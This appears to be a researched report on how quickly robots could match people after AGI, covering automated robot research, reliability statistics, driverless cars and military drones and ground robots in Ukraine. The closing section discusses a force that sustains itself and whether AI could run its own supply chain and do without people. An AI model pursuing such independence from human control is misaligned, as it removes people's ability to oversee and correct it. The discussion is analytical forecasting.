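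AGI should make fewer mistakes of this kind, since a careful human researcher would check such a program. But better judgement would not remove every limit Wang and colleagues ran into. Practice wore through the pads on the robot's grippers. When an agent trained a VLA on its own successful attempts, the VLA did about as well as the agent's programs on simple simulated tasks. On harder ones, the VLA succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 68% for the programs. The simulator for the harder tasks was slow and produced only about a seventh as many examples per hour. Researchers working on software may therefore have to wait for computers as well as robots.

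The same agents sometimes learned very quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 taught a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad in two and a half hours, practising only on the real hand. The hand then typed the first 100 digits of π three times, at about five keys a second, with one wrong digit in total. The researchers later tried to build an accurate simulation of the hand and found it difficult.

Programming skill is a poor predictor of which AI will be good at this research. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems up to 17 rounds to improve their own robot programs on each of 18 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved one despite scoring higher on some coding tests. Systems that did well on perception tests tended to recover better from failure. With only six systems, this could be a coincidence, but it makes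 sense that an agent has to see what went wrong before it can fix it.

Revision helped the better systems a lot. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averages about 22% on all 42 tasks in the same benchmark when it simply controls the robot. However, Li and colleagues counted a task as solved after a single success with the objects in one fixed arrangement. When they ran finished programs unchanged on new arrangements, the programs succeeded in 25 of 60 trials.

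People may still be better at judging which version of a policy to keep. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that trains, tests and improves robot policies unattended. In the one case Yu measured, the system did not choose better versions than a person would.

These experiments support the optimists about software. Agents can already do most of the desk work and run many of the trials, while people set up the equipment. But the tasks are short, and an agent can tell within seconds or minutes whether it has succeeded. Research on a robot that has to work unsupervised for months would produce results much more slowly.

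### Research on robot bodies

Designing a robot's body is harder to automate because somebody has to build it. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap, a seesaw and a rope. The systems could use 132 types of part that fit toy building bricks, plus motors and a 3D-printed part of their own design. They also wrote the program that ran the motors.

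The first 15 designs that worked in simulation failed in all 44 attempts on the real course. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. One of the AI systems then asked for measurements of the parts and used them, along with videos of the failures, to correct the simulator. For example, one kind of connecting pin held with less than a fifth of the assumed torque.

With the corrected simulator, 66% of the designs that worked in simulation also worked in reality. At the two easier levels of difficulty, 73% did, and this rose to 93% after the agents watched videos of their robots failing and redesigned them once. A robot passed if it crossed the obstacle in any of three attempts, so these figures are weak evidence of reliability.

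The agents simulated 12,774 different robots, but people built only 135 of them, or about one in 95. Building, repairing and testing those took an estimated 240 hours, less than two hours per robot. AI could reduce the physical share of hardware research in the same way, by testing most ideas in simulation and building only the promising ones. This works only after someone has measured the real parts, as the first 15 failures showed.

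The agents also found working designs less often as the tasks got harder, succeeding in simulation on 98% of tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest. Designing a single robot that could cross all ten obstacles was much harder than designing a separate robot for each. Designing a general-purpose robot hand is like designing the single robot, because one design has to suit a great many tasks.

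Other experiments were run only in simulation. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent redesigned a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. It adjusted about 1,650 values in the computer model and reduced the measure of strain by a third, using 15 simulations and $19 worth of model calls. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests whether agents can turn a vague request into a working mechanism, across 46 kinds of mechanism. Both papers are evidence that AI can speed up the desk work of mechanical engineering, but they don't show how much building and testing would remain.

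No AI in these projects developed a new motor, artificial muscle or touch sensor. Inference Magazine considers new hardware of this kind necessary for robots to match people at every task. A toy-brick robot takes two hours to build because its parts already exist. A new finger actuator may require a material that nobody has made, a process for making it consistently and a long test to find out how it fails. The share f could be several times larger for that kind of research than for software.

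### Estimates of the lag

Published estimates of the lag range from almost nothing to decades. They are based on different assumptions about how much research is left and how fast it will go.

AI 2027 is among the fastest scenarios. In it, machines do most of the work in the economy by about 2029, roughly two years after AI research takes off, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors. The scenario assumes superintelligent AI researchers and an arms race in which the United States and China pursue full automation over public objections. The post's answer is "sort of no" on whether the team really expected things to move this fast.

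In 2026, Kokotajlo's team described its preferred scenario, in which a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence until 2040. Even in that scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so machines must be doing most physical jobs years before superintelligence arrives. The scenario is a proposal, not a new forecast, but it suggests the team doesn't think capable robots depend on superintelligence.

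Binder expects little delay because he thinks the robots need ordinary engineering and no new science. The first designs could be imperfect, and the AIs operating them could report exactly what was wrong. Engineers would improve the robots during the several years it takes to manufacture them in large numbers, so most of this work would add no further delay. His estimate depends more on his view that most physical work doesn't require good hands than on fast research.

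Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. By comparison, the computing that AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. Forethought doesn't give a date, and estimating the lag requires an assumption about how much better robots need to be. If they had to become eight times as efficient, for example, that would take three doublings, or 3 to 12 years at today's pace. It would take 1.2 to 4.8 years if AI made the research 2.5 times faster, which is the limit when 40% of the research is physical work that AI can't speed up.

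The factor of eight is only an illustration, and efficiency does not measure capability well, since a robot could get cheaper every year and still be unable to find a bolt by feel.

*Android Dreams* (2025) is a scenario by someone who has worked on robots at Tesla Optimus and the startup Dyna. In it, researchers remove the last obstacle to human-level AI on computers in 2029 by giving models long-term memory that lets them learn as they work. Robots that can do most jobs about as well as an average person, even in an unfamiliar place, arrive sometime between 2031 and 2045. The lag is at least two years and could be much longer. By 2045, robots account for half of the world's GDP.

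The scenario's timetable depends on assumptions about training data. In the scenario, teleoperation teaches robots narrow jobs such as folding towels, and video of people at work then extends them to manufacturing and farming, one task at a time. General robots have to wait until researchers at an AI company discover how to train them on ordinary video. The early part of the timetable looks reasonable so far, since it has humanoid companies relying on video of human workers by 2027, and such video already makes up most of the training data for NVIDIA's GR00T 2. But general robots depend on a single discovery, which millions of AI researchers might make sooner than in the scenario.

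Brooks gives the longest estimate. He doesn't expect humanoids to match people at manual work for decades. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, he replied that his argument wasn't about speed and that robots would not learn the tasks at all with current approaches. His forecast is about current robotics research, so it isn't an estimate of the lag after AGI.

Brooks's "decades" can be roughly converted into a lag after AGI. The least it could mean is twenty years. If 40% of the research is physical, as assumed earlier, and AI did the desk work 100 times faster, the twenty years would become 8.1. If parallel trials and better planning also cut the physical work to a fifth, as in the table, they would become 1.7. Someone who agrees with Brooks about how hard dexterity is could therefore still expect a lag of about two years or about eight, depending on how much AI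 can speed up the building and testing.

The lower figure is more plausible for robots that use existing arms and grippers, because agents have already learned some real tasks with only minutes or hours of robot time. If the remaining work needs hands with much better touch and durability, as Brooks argues, a lag of several years is more likely. Nobody has yet tested AI researchers on the slowest parts of that work.

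## Reliability: from a working demonstration to a dependable robot

A robot that can do a job may still fail at it too often to be worth using. GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on a few simple tasks, and Generalist says some jobs would need a higher rate. How much higher depends on how many steps the job has and how serious each failure is.

### What a success rate means on the job

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the robot can't correct its mistakes, the whole job succeeds with probability

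p<sup>n</sup>

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step job about 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job about 95% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Other jobs consist of one step repeated all day. Suppose a warehouse robot picks 300 items an hour, and each failure takes a worker two minutes to fix.

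| Success rate | 50-step jobs finished | Failed picks per hour | Failed picks per 20-hour day | Robots one worker can look after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 15 | 300 | 2 |
| 99% | 61% | 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.3 | 6 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1,000 |

At 95% reliability, a warehouse with a hundred robots would need 50 people to deal with failures, so it would save little labour, whereas at 99.9% it would need only one. These figures assume that failures are evenly spaced, but they tend to cluster, because a robot that misjudges one shiny box will probably misjudge the rest of the pallet. The warehouse would therefore need some spare staff.

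### Epoch AI's ratings

In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them dependably. They judged each task by the robot that did it best, humanoid or not. They excluded scripted and teleoperated machines, which make up most industrial robots in use.

| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
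| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown separate skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work within a limited area or scope | Taking a person through a building; delivering food |
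| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and it pays | Picking warehouse goods; inspecting things underwater |

All three tasks that mainly involve moving about have reached pilot or production deployment, but only one of the 11 handling tasks has. Moving about requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off course without trouble when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

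Warehouse picking is the exception because the owner can design the workspace around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods, works at close to human speed in an area closed to people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. By the table above, robots that succeed 99% of the time need ten times as many helpers as robots that succeed 99.9% of the time.

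Results with cables depended on how easy the socket was to reach. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Nobody had tried fully wiring a PC, where the case is cramped and blocks the view. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

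Reliability varied most in housework. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75%. A robot from Dyna folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, and Dyna's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers. About five of the 850 napkins must have come out badly, which does almost no harm. Mistakes matter more in cooking because some, such as overcooking pasta, can't be undone.

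### Why transfer matters so much

A success rate holds only for the conditions of the test. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key in two particular locks, which is weak evidence of how it would do with a third. Rivière and Denain call transfer, the ability to apply a skill in new situations, the main bottleneck for this reason. A purpose-built machine will usually do a job better than a robot that can work only with the objects it trained on, and the jobs that no purpose-built machine can do are mostly those in which the objects keep changing. Most people would want a household robot to handle a new frying pan without retraining, for example.

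They consider speed a smaller problem. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work longer hours or do the laundry while its owner is out.

Transfer would matter less if retraining were quick. GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from a few minutes of demonstrations, and an AGI could arrange this training itself whenever a robot encountered a new appliance. The robot would still have to recognise that the appliance was unfamiliar before damaging anything.

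### Results since February

The best new evidence on transfer comes from Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The robots succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. This strengthens the case for rating laundry and tidying as validated in the lab, but it doesn't justify a higher rating, because a robot that leaves nearly half its tasks unfinished isn't ready for paying customers.

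The success rate reported in the spring was much lower. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing at about 88% of household tasks. Robots may have improved between April and September, but the two numbers also measure different things, since beds and towels are among the easier chores.

Package sorting has probably moved from the lab to pilot deployment. By late May, a humanoid was sorting parcels at a China Post logistics site in Guangzhou, turning each one so its label faced up and dropping it into the right slot. At about the same time, Figure's robots were sorting parcels around the clock in California on a livestream.

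MIT Technology Review was gloomier in October. It reported, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything else. 1X's NEO still needed a remote operator for most household tasks, and Agility Robotics' machines at customers' sites did only simple things such as moving bins. Agility's Jonathan Hurst expected robots to take ten years to become useful in homes. Figure's results suggest that "highly likely to fail" is now too strong for simple chores in a new home. Hurst's estimate, like Brooks's "decades", assumes that research continues at roughly its current pace.

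### Humanoids on trial in factories

Several carmakers are testing humanoids. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moves parts from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes a BMW vice-president saying the robot is still slower than people. Ben Armstrong of MIT doubts that speed is the main issue. He calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many of the same repetitive jobs.

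In China, the sewing technology company Aitu is testing robots that feed cloth to sewing machines. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the company's figures for one product and one type of fabric. The robot separates the pieces correctly 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the sewing that follows passes inspection. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 95% of attempts end in acceptable work.

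Aitu's chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20% to 30% of a worker's, according to 羊城晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). At a trade fair, it took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table. Aitu still expects the robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do five eighths of what a worker does in an eight-hour shift. Over 18 months, that is worth about 11 months of one worker's wages, so the estimate holds only if the robot is very cheap or has become much faster.

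Another robot, PIABOT's G2, has worked faster than people at a narrow job. A worker took about 18 seconds per part to tap holes in seat-belt parts, while the robot took as little as 12.9. The company says a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a trial at an electronics factory.

A perfect shift doesn't prove a perfect robot. If each task fails with probability q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

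q ≈ 3 / n

For 2,283 tasks, q is about 0.13%. The G2 could therefore average as many as three errors a shift and still complete one shift in 20 without any. Generalist shows GEN-1 folding T-shirts 86 times in a row, which by the same rule is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3.5%. The evidence is weaker still if a company films many runs and publishes the best.

Speed and success rates also don't measure uptime, the share of scheduled hours that a robot works. One of the reporters in China went to see the humanoids at the carmaker Zeekr's factory, but all of them were back in the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers turned down visits, and most often gave the same reason. According to the Epoch review, cleaning robots from Loki Robotics had worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations.

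Agility may provide better figures, since it listed its shares in November 2026 and must now report to investors every quarter. Black (2026) notes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that Agility's newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but their high cost is holding back sales.

Aitu's general manager expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots work in single processes, and to begin using them for several coordinated tasks between 2028 and 2030. Dust and reflections interfere with the cameras, parts overheat or wear out in continuous use, and equipment from different makers lacks common interfaces. AGI could write the missing interfaces quickly, but it would still have to wait for the robots to run before it could see which parts wore out.

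### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of a robot going from demonstration to dependable service. Google began testing on public roads in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, began charging for rides in Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver in the car, and opened fully driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. It did not offer public rides on freeways until November 2025, 16 years after the first tests.

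Waymo now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In its own safety analyses, the company has found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Despite that record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto, two incidents led to the decision. Three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. But its cars had entered construction zones before, and the department found that the company's corrections had not stopped them. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars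 can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

Waymo then suspended all its freeway rides, which it had been offering in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order applied only within the state, so the pause elsewhere was Waymo's own choice. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California once before in 2026.

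Regulation explains little of the delay before 2020. Arizona put few restrictions on driverless cars, yet Waymo did not open driverless rides to everyone in Phoenix until that year. Much of the delay came from the limits of AI, since Google started about three years before deep learning made computers good at recognising objects. The construction closures look like an AI problem too, since an adult who had never seen that stretch of road would understand a row of cones. An AGI should too, if it could run fast enough in the car or pass its judgement to a system that could.

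Caution accounts for another part of the delay, and it would be harder for AGI to remove. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in stages on public roads, and its cars drove on California's freeways for years before they carried the public there. Some of this testing was unavoidable because deaths are rare, at about one for every 80 million miles that Americans drive. By the 3/n rule, a company would need some 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Injury crashes are much more common, so the company could show years earlier that its cars have fewer of them than human drivers do.

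The 17 years since 2009 are therefore a poor estimate of how long other robots would take to become dependable after AGI. They include a long wait for better AI, and few robots could kill someone as easily as a car can. A robot arm can also stop when it is unsure what to do, whereas a car that stops may block the road, as Waymo's cars did at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. On the other hand, a general household robot could go wrong in far more ways than a car, which only has to steer, accelerate and brake, mostly while avoiding contact with anything.

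The regulator imposed the freeway ban without weighing the closures against the injuries that Waymo's cars had avoided elsewhere. Robots may similarly lose permission to work if they make mistakes that no human worker would, even if they make fewer mistakes overall.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The 61% figure for a 50-step job assumed that the robot couldn't correct anything. People make small mistakes all the time when they cook or build furniture, and put most of them right without thinking about it. If a robot notices a failed step with probability d and tries again once, the chance of getting past that step rises from p to

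p + (1 − p)dp

With p at 99%, a robot that noticed every failure would finish 99.5% of its 50-step jobs. If it noticed nine failures in ten, it would finish about 95%, and if it noticed half, 78%. An AI that is good at checking its own work could therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in the basic skill would, without any change to the robot's hands.

Today's robots already recover from some mistakes. When Generalist's GEN-1 knocked a washer out of position while sorting car parts, it sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, and sometimes got a better grip by wedging it partway into a slot or using its other hand. Generalist says these recoveries go well beyond the training data, but warns that a robot may also improvise something its owner doesn't want.

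Checking a robot's moves can increase failures if the checker rejects too many good ones. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 moves, of which 10 would fail. A supervising AI catches nine of the ten but also rejects 2% of the good moves, about 20, and half of the moves it substitutes fail. The robot then fails about 15 times instead of 10, counting the one failure the supervisor missed, four or five among the replacements for bad moves, and about 10 among the replacements for good ones. If the supervisor rejected only two good moves, there would be six or seven failures.

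Anthropic found that newer language models are better at recognising when a robot policy's next move will fail, and that the best of them now lose only a little of the policy's value when they supervise it. If this trend continues, an AGI would be a useful supervisor of a fast policy even if it were too slow to control the robot directly.

It would still have to notice that something was wrong. Some failures are invisible to a camera, such as a plug that hasn't gone all the way in. Tan Dapeng, an engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, gives the example of a nut that is slightly out of spec. An experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand before tightening it, but a robot that doesn't feel the resistance may strip the thread.

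A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and carry on, but trying again won't fix a stripped thread or a broken glass. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of steps and one failure in ten does damage. Even if it recovered from every other failure, it would do damage in 0.1% of steps and finish only about 95% of 50-step jobs without breaking anything. At the same rates, a warehouse robot that performed about 6,000 steps a day would ruin about six items a day.

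AGI would have to prevent such failures by foreseeing them. It could move more slowly near fragile things, test a grip before lifting, or ask a person when it was unsure. Newman lists surprises that a general-purpose robot would have to plan around, including a stuck bolt and a child who runs into the kitchen. An AI with an adult's common sense would know that both can happen and allow for them. It couldn't foresee a failure whose cause nobody had yet discovered, such as a cable that frays where it rubs against a bracket.

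### Finding rare failures

Suppose the maker of a household robot wants to be fairly sure that it injures someone less than once in every 10,000 hours of work. By the 3/n rule, the maker would need 30,000 hours of work without an injury. That would take one robot more than four years at 20 hours a day, but a thousand robots could do it in a day and a half.

Large fleets therefore make rare accidents much quicker to find, but they help less with some other faults. If a gear wears out after 5,000 hours, a thousand new robots will all run for 250 days before anyone sees it happen. A thousand robots in identical warehouses will also encounter the same few situations repeatedly, just as Ambi's machines keep handling parcels. And after each important change to the software or the hand, some of the old evidence no longer applies.

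Testing on real robots also takes labour. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that someone has to put the objects back after each trial, which isn't necessary when testing language models. AGI could reduce this labour by having robots reset their own tests, and it could learn more from each hour of testing by studying near misses as well as accidents. If a robot almost drops a pan once a day, its maker can start correcting the fault before someone is hurt.

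Companies can also accumulate operating hours while the robots earn money, if they start with work in which failures are tolerable. A factory can use a robot whose rarest faults are still unknown as long as they ruin no more than a few parts, and armies may tolerate losses that no factory would. In those settings, companies could improve reliability while manufacturing the robots, so it might add little to the total delay. A family with a toddler would want evidence that a robot was safe around small children before it arrived, and a million hours of factory work would provide very little of that evidence.

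## What automated military force requires of robots

An army can tolerate losing machines, so robots may be useful in war years before they are useful in homes. The dexterity they need depends on how much of the work that supports the fighting they also take over. Automated force, meaning military or coercive power that machines exercise with few or no human soldiers, has three levels.

| Kind of force | What people still do | Physical skills the machines need |
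|---|---|---|
| Supported machines | Load, recover and repair the machines, and hold buildings | Flying, driving or sailing, and aiming a weapon |
| Army without soldiers | Make weapons, fuel and spare parts in civilian industry | Also loading, field repair, building shelters, and searching and holding buildings |
| Self-sustaining force | Nothing | Also mining, manufacturing, construction, and the upkeep of factories and power plants |

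Flying, driving and sailing need almost no manipulation, and flying is also easier to learn in simulation. A drone that destroys itself on its target doesn't have to land, but someone has to prepare it before takeoff.

### Armed drones and the people behind them

Drones already carry out most strikes in Ukraine. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put their share at 95% (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts it at about 80% for both sides.

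Most of these drones have had little autonomy. Ukraine ordered nearly two million in 2024, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. That guidance took over only for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

By 2026, according to CSIS, Ukrainian drones routinely used AI to recognise targets and help with navigation. But no country had fielded a machine that could take a goal and carry out the whole mission by itself. Russia's V2U strike drone came closest. Ukrainian forces intercepted one in October 2025, and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the V2U finds and selects its own targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

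A small strike drone typically needs a crew of three to six people. CSIS lists a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor data, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. AGI could by definition do the work of the pilot, the operator and the commander, provided it could run on the drone or stay in contact with it. Only the engineer's job requires handling physical objects, so AGI could remove most of the labour of operating a drone without any improvement in robot hands.

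Policy might still keep people in those jobs. In Ukraine, people decide whether to attack and can override autonomous functions at any time, The Decoder reports. The main US rule, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and CSIS wants the new version to cover software that assigns targets to a whole fleet. The Pentagon set up an autonomous-warfare group in late 2025 with $225 million and requested about $54 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027.

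### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that the official total for the year has since passed 203,000.

In one brigade described in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), about 95% of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. According to UNITED24 Media, a single robot can carry 500 kg, which might otherwise take ten soldiers on foot. The robot only has to drive, because people can load and unload it.

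Even driving over broken ground is hard for robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop robots, most of which have wheels or tracks. Legs might help, but the humanoid that learned to climb in simulation faced only hard, fixed obstacles and was not under fire. Wheels and tracks are also cheaper and simpler than legs, and their spare parts are easier to find.

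People still drive most ground robots by remote control. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, Bidochko reports. There are signs of change. One Ukrainian robot covered almost 20 km with nobody steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and drones. Like a tidy warehouse, the scan removed much of the need for transfer. In December, Katola (2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*) reported an operation that the robots' maker calls the first of its kind in the world.

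A robot that steers itself still needs human help. According to the Lowy Institute, each mission typically takes a team of soldiers to supervise and support the robot. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes how soldiers have to walk several kilometres under threat of attack to recover a robot that gets stuck in mud or runs out of battery.

RAND therefore concludes that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. But they can greatly reduce the number in the most dangerous places. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that in some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that one Ukrainian corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. Vadym Poritskyi, who develops ground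 robots, told Robot Today that within two or three years the first line would consist only of robots, with people still behind it to maintain, repair and replace them.

### What soldiers would still have to do

In late 2025, a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days with no soldier present. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so someone had to service it about 22 times. Servicing the robot required dexterity that watching over open ground did not.

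Taking ground is harder than holding it. Robots captured a Russian position in the spring of 2026. RAND calls this a milestone but warns against overinterpreting it. That autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots, without any soldiers, to attack Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

The Jerusalem Post reports that ground robots also can't clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can. To clear a building, soldiers open doors, move furniture, climb stairs and search people. At least two prisoners have surrendered to one unit's ground robots, but a machine without arms couldn't search them or restrain one who resisted. An army that had to occupy a city would need these skills every day.

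Repair may be the last of a soldier's jobs to be automated, as in industry. Many Ukrainian units buy from several manufacturers so that one missile strike or late shipment doesn't leave them without robots. This creates a "logistical hell" of spare parts, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, and the units need specialists who can work with a dozen different systems. AGI could know how to repair every system, but replacing a bent axle would still take a person or a robot with hands.

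Armies can avoid some of this work by redesigning equipment. If every vehicle took the same battery and ammunition container, a simple robot arm could probably load both. A Ukrainian research institute already lists automatic loading and unloading among the near-term priorities for ground robots, Bidochko reports. The head of a Ukrainian foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will also have to be wider and smoother so that robots can move through them.

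An army could also discard broken robots instead of repairing them. One brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day, according to Bidochko. At that rate, it would need roughly 700 to 1,800 replacements a year even if its mechanics fixed every other damaged robot. An army that stopped repairing robots in the field would need fewer soldiers but more factory workers, so it could do without soldiers sooner but would depend more on civilians.

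### Reliability against an enemy

Robots can be less reliable in war when a failure means losing only a machine. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to retrieve him before a seventh brought him back alive. No warehouse would keep using a robot that failed six times out of seven, but sending people to rescue the soldier could have gotten several of them killed.

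Numbers can make up for unreliable machines as long as the machines fail independently. If each robot gets through with probability s, the chance that at least one of n robots gets through is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>

If each robot independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one robot in a group of ten succeeds about 97% of the time. But an enemy can make them all fail at once. Suppose that half the time the enemy can stop every robot of that type, and that otherwise each robot independently has a 60% chance of success. A single robot still succeeds 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 50%, whether the group has ten robots or a hundred.

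Jamming is one such common cause of failure. CSIS calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, since most of them become useless without it. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and can break. The alternative is to give the robot enough onboard computing power to operate alone, which RAND says makes it much more expensive and complex. AGI would make such a robot more capable, but only if a good enough model could run on a small computer.

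An enemy can also exploit failures that would otherwise be rare. A warehouse robot that misjudges one box in 10,000 seldom causes trouble, but an enemy who found a similar weakness in a military robot could trigger it every time, for example with a camouflage pattern that fools its targeting system. The 3/n rule would then no longer apply, however long the robot's record of success, because it assumes that future conditions will resemble the test, and the enemy has deliberately changed them.

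There are also some mistakes that no army would accept, even one that tolerates heavy losses of equipment. An armed robot that mistakes its own side for the enemy kills the people it was meant to protect, while a supply robot that drives into a ditch only wastes its cargo. Tolerance for losses is therefore a better reason to automate supply than to let machines choose targets.

An automated force also has to replace heavy losses. Destroyed ground robots litter the roads to Kostyantynivka, according to CEPA. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 is only 3,213, so the 4,000 figure is doubtful. But the effect on supply runs is plausible, because an army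 that loses robots faster than its factories can replace them has to send people again.

### A force that sustains itself

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. At 200,000 a month, a stockpile of a million would last five months. A force that fought less would use them up more slowly, but batteries and other parts degrade even in storage. To last for years without people, a force would need its own mines, chip factories, power stations and repair shops.

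An automated military force would need robots for all the awkward jobs that could become bottlenecks in an automated economy, including wiring, repairs in cramped old plants and work done by feel. These jobs are also spread across many places. In the debate with Cotra, Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles, crawl through tight spaces to connect fibres, or have to be at a particular mine in Chile when something goes wrong.

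Even robots with good hands might lack the skills to run a supply chain. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, such as which settings keep a particular machine from producing faults. AI Impacts similarly argues that robots with hands as good as a person's would not automatically have such skills. An AI would have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain before it could safely do without people.

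Cotra replies that chip production is so profitable that companies will probably train AI systems on much of this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. She thinks AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves without people are more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

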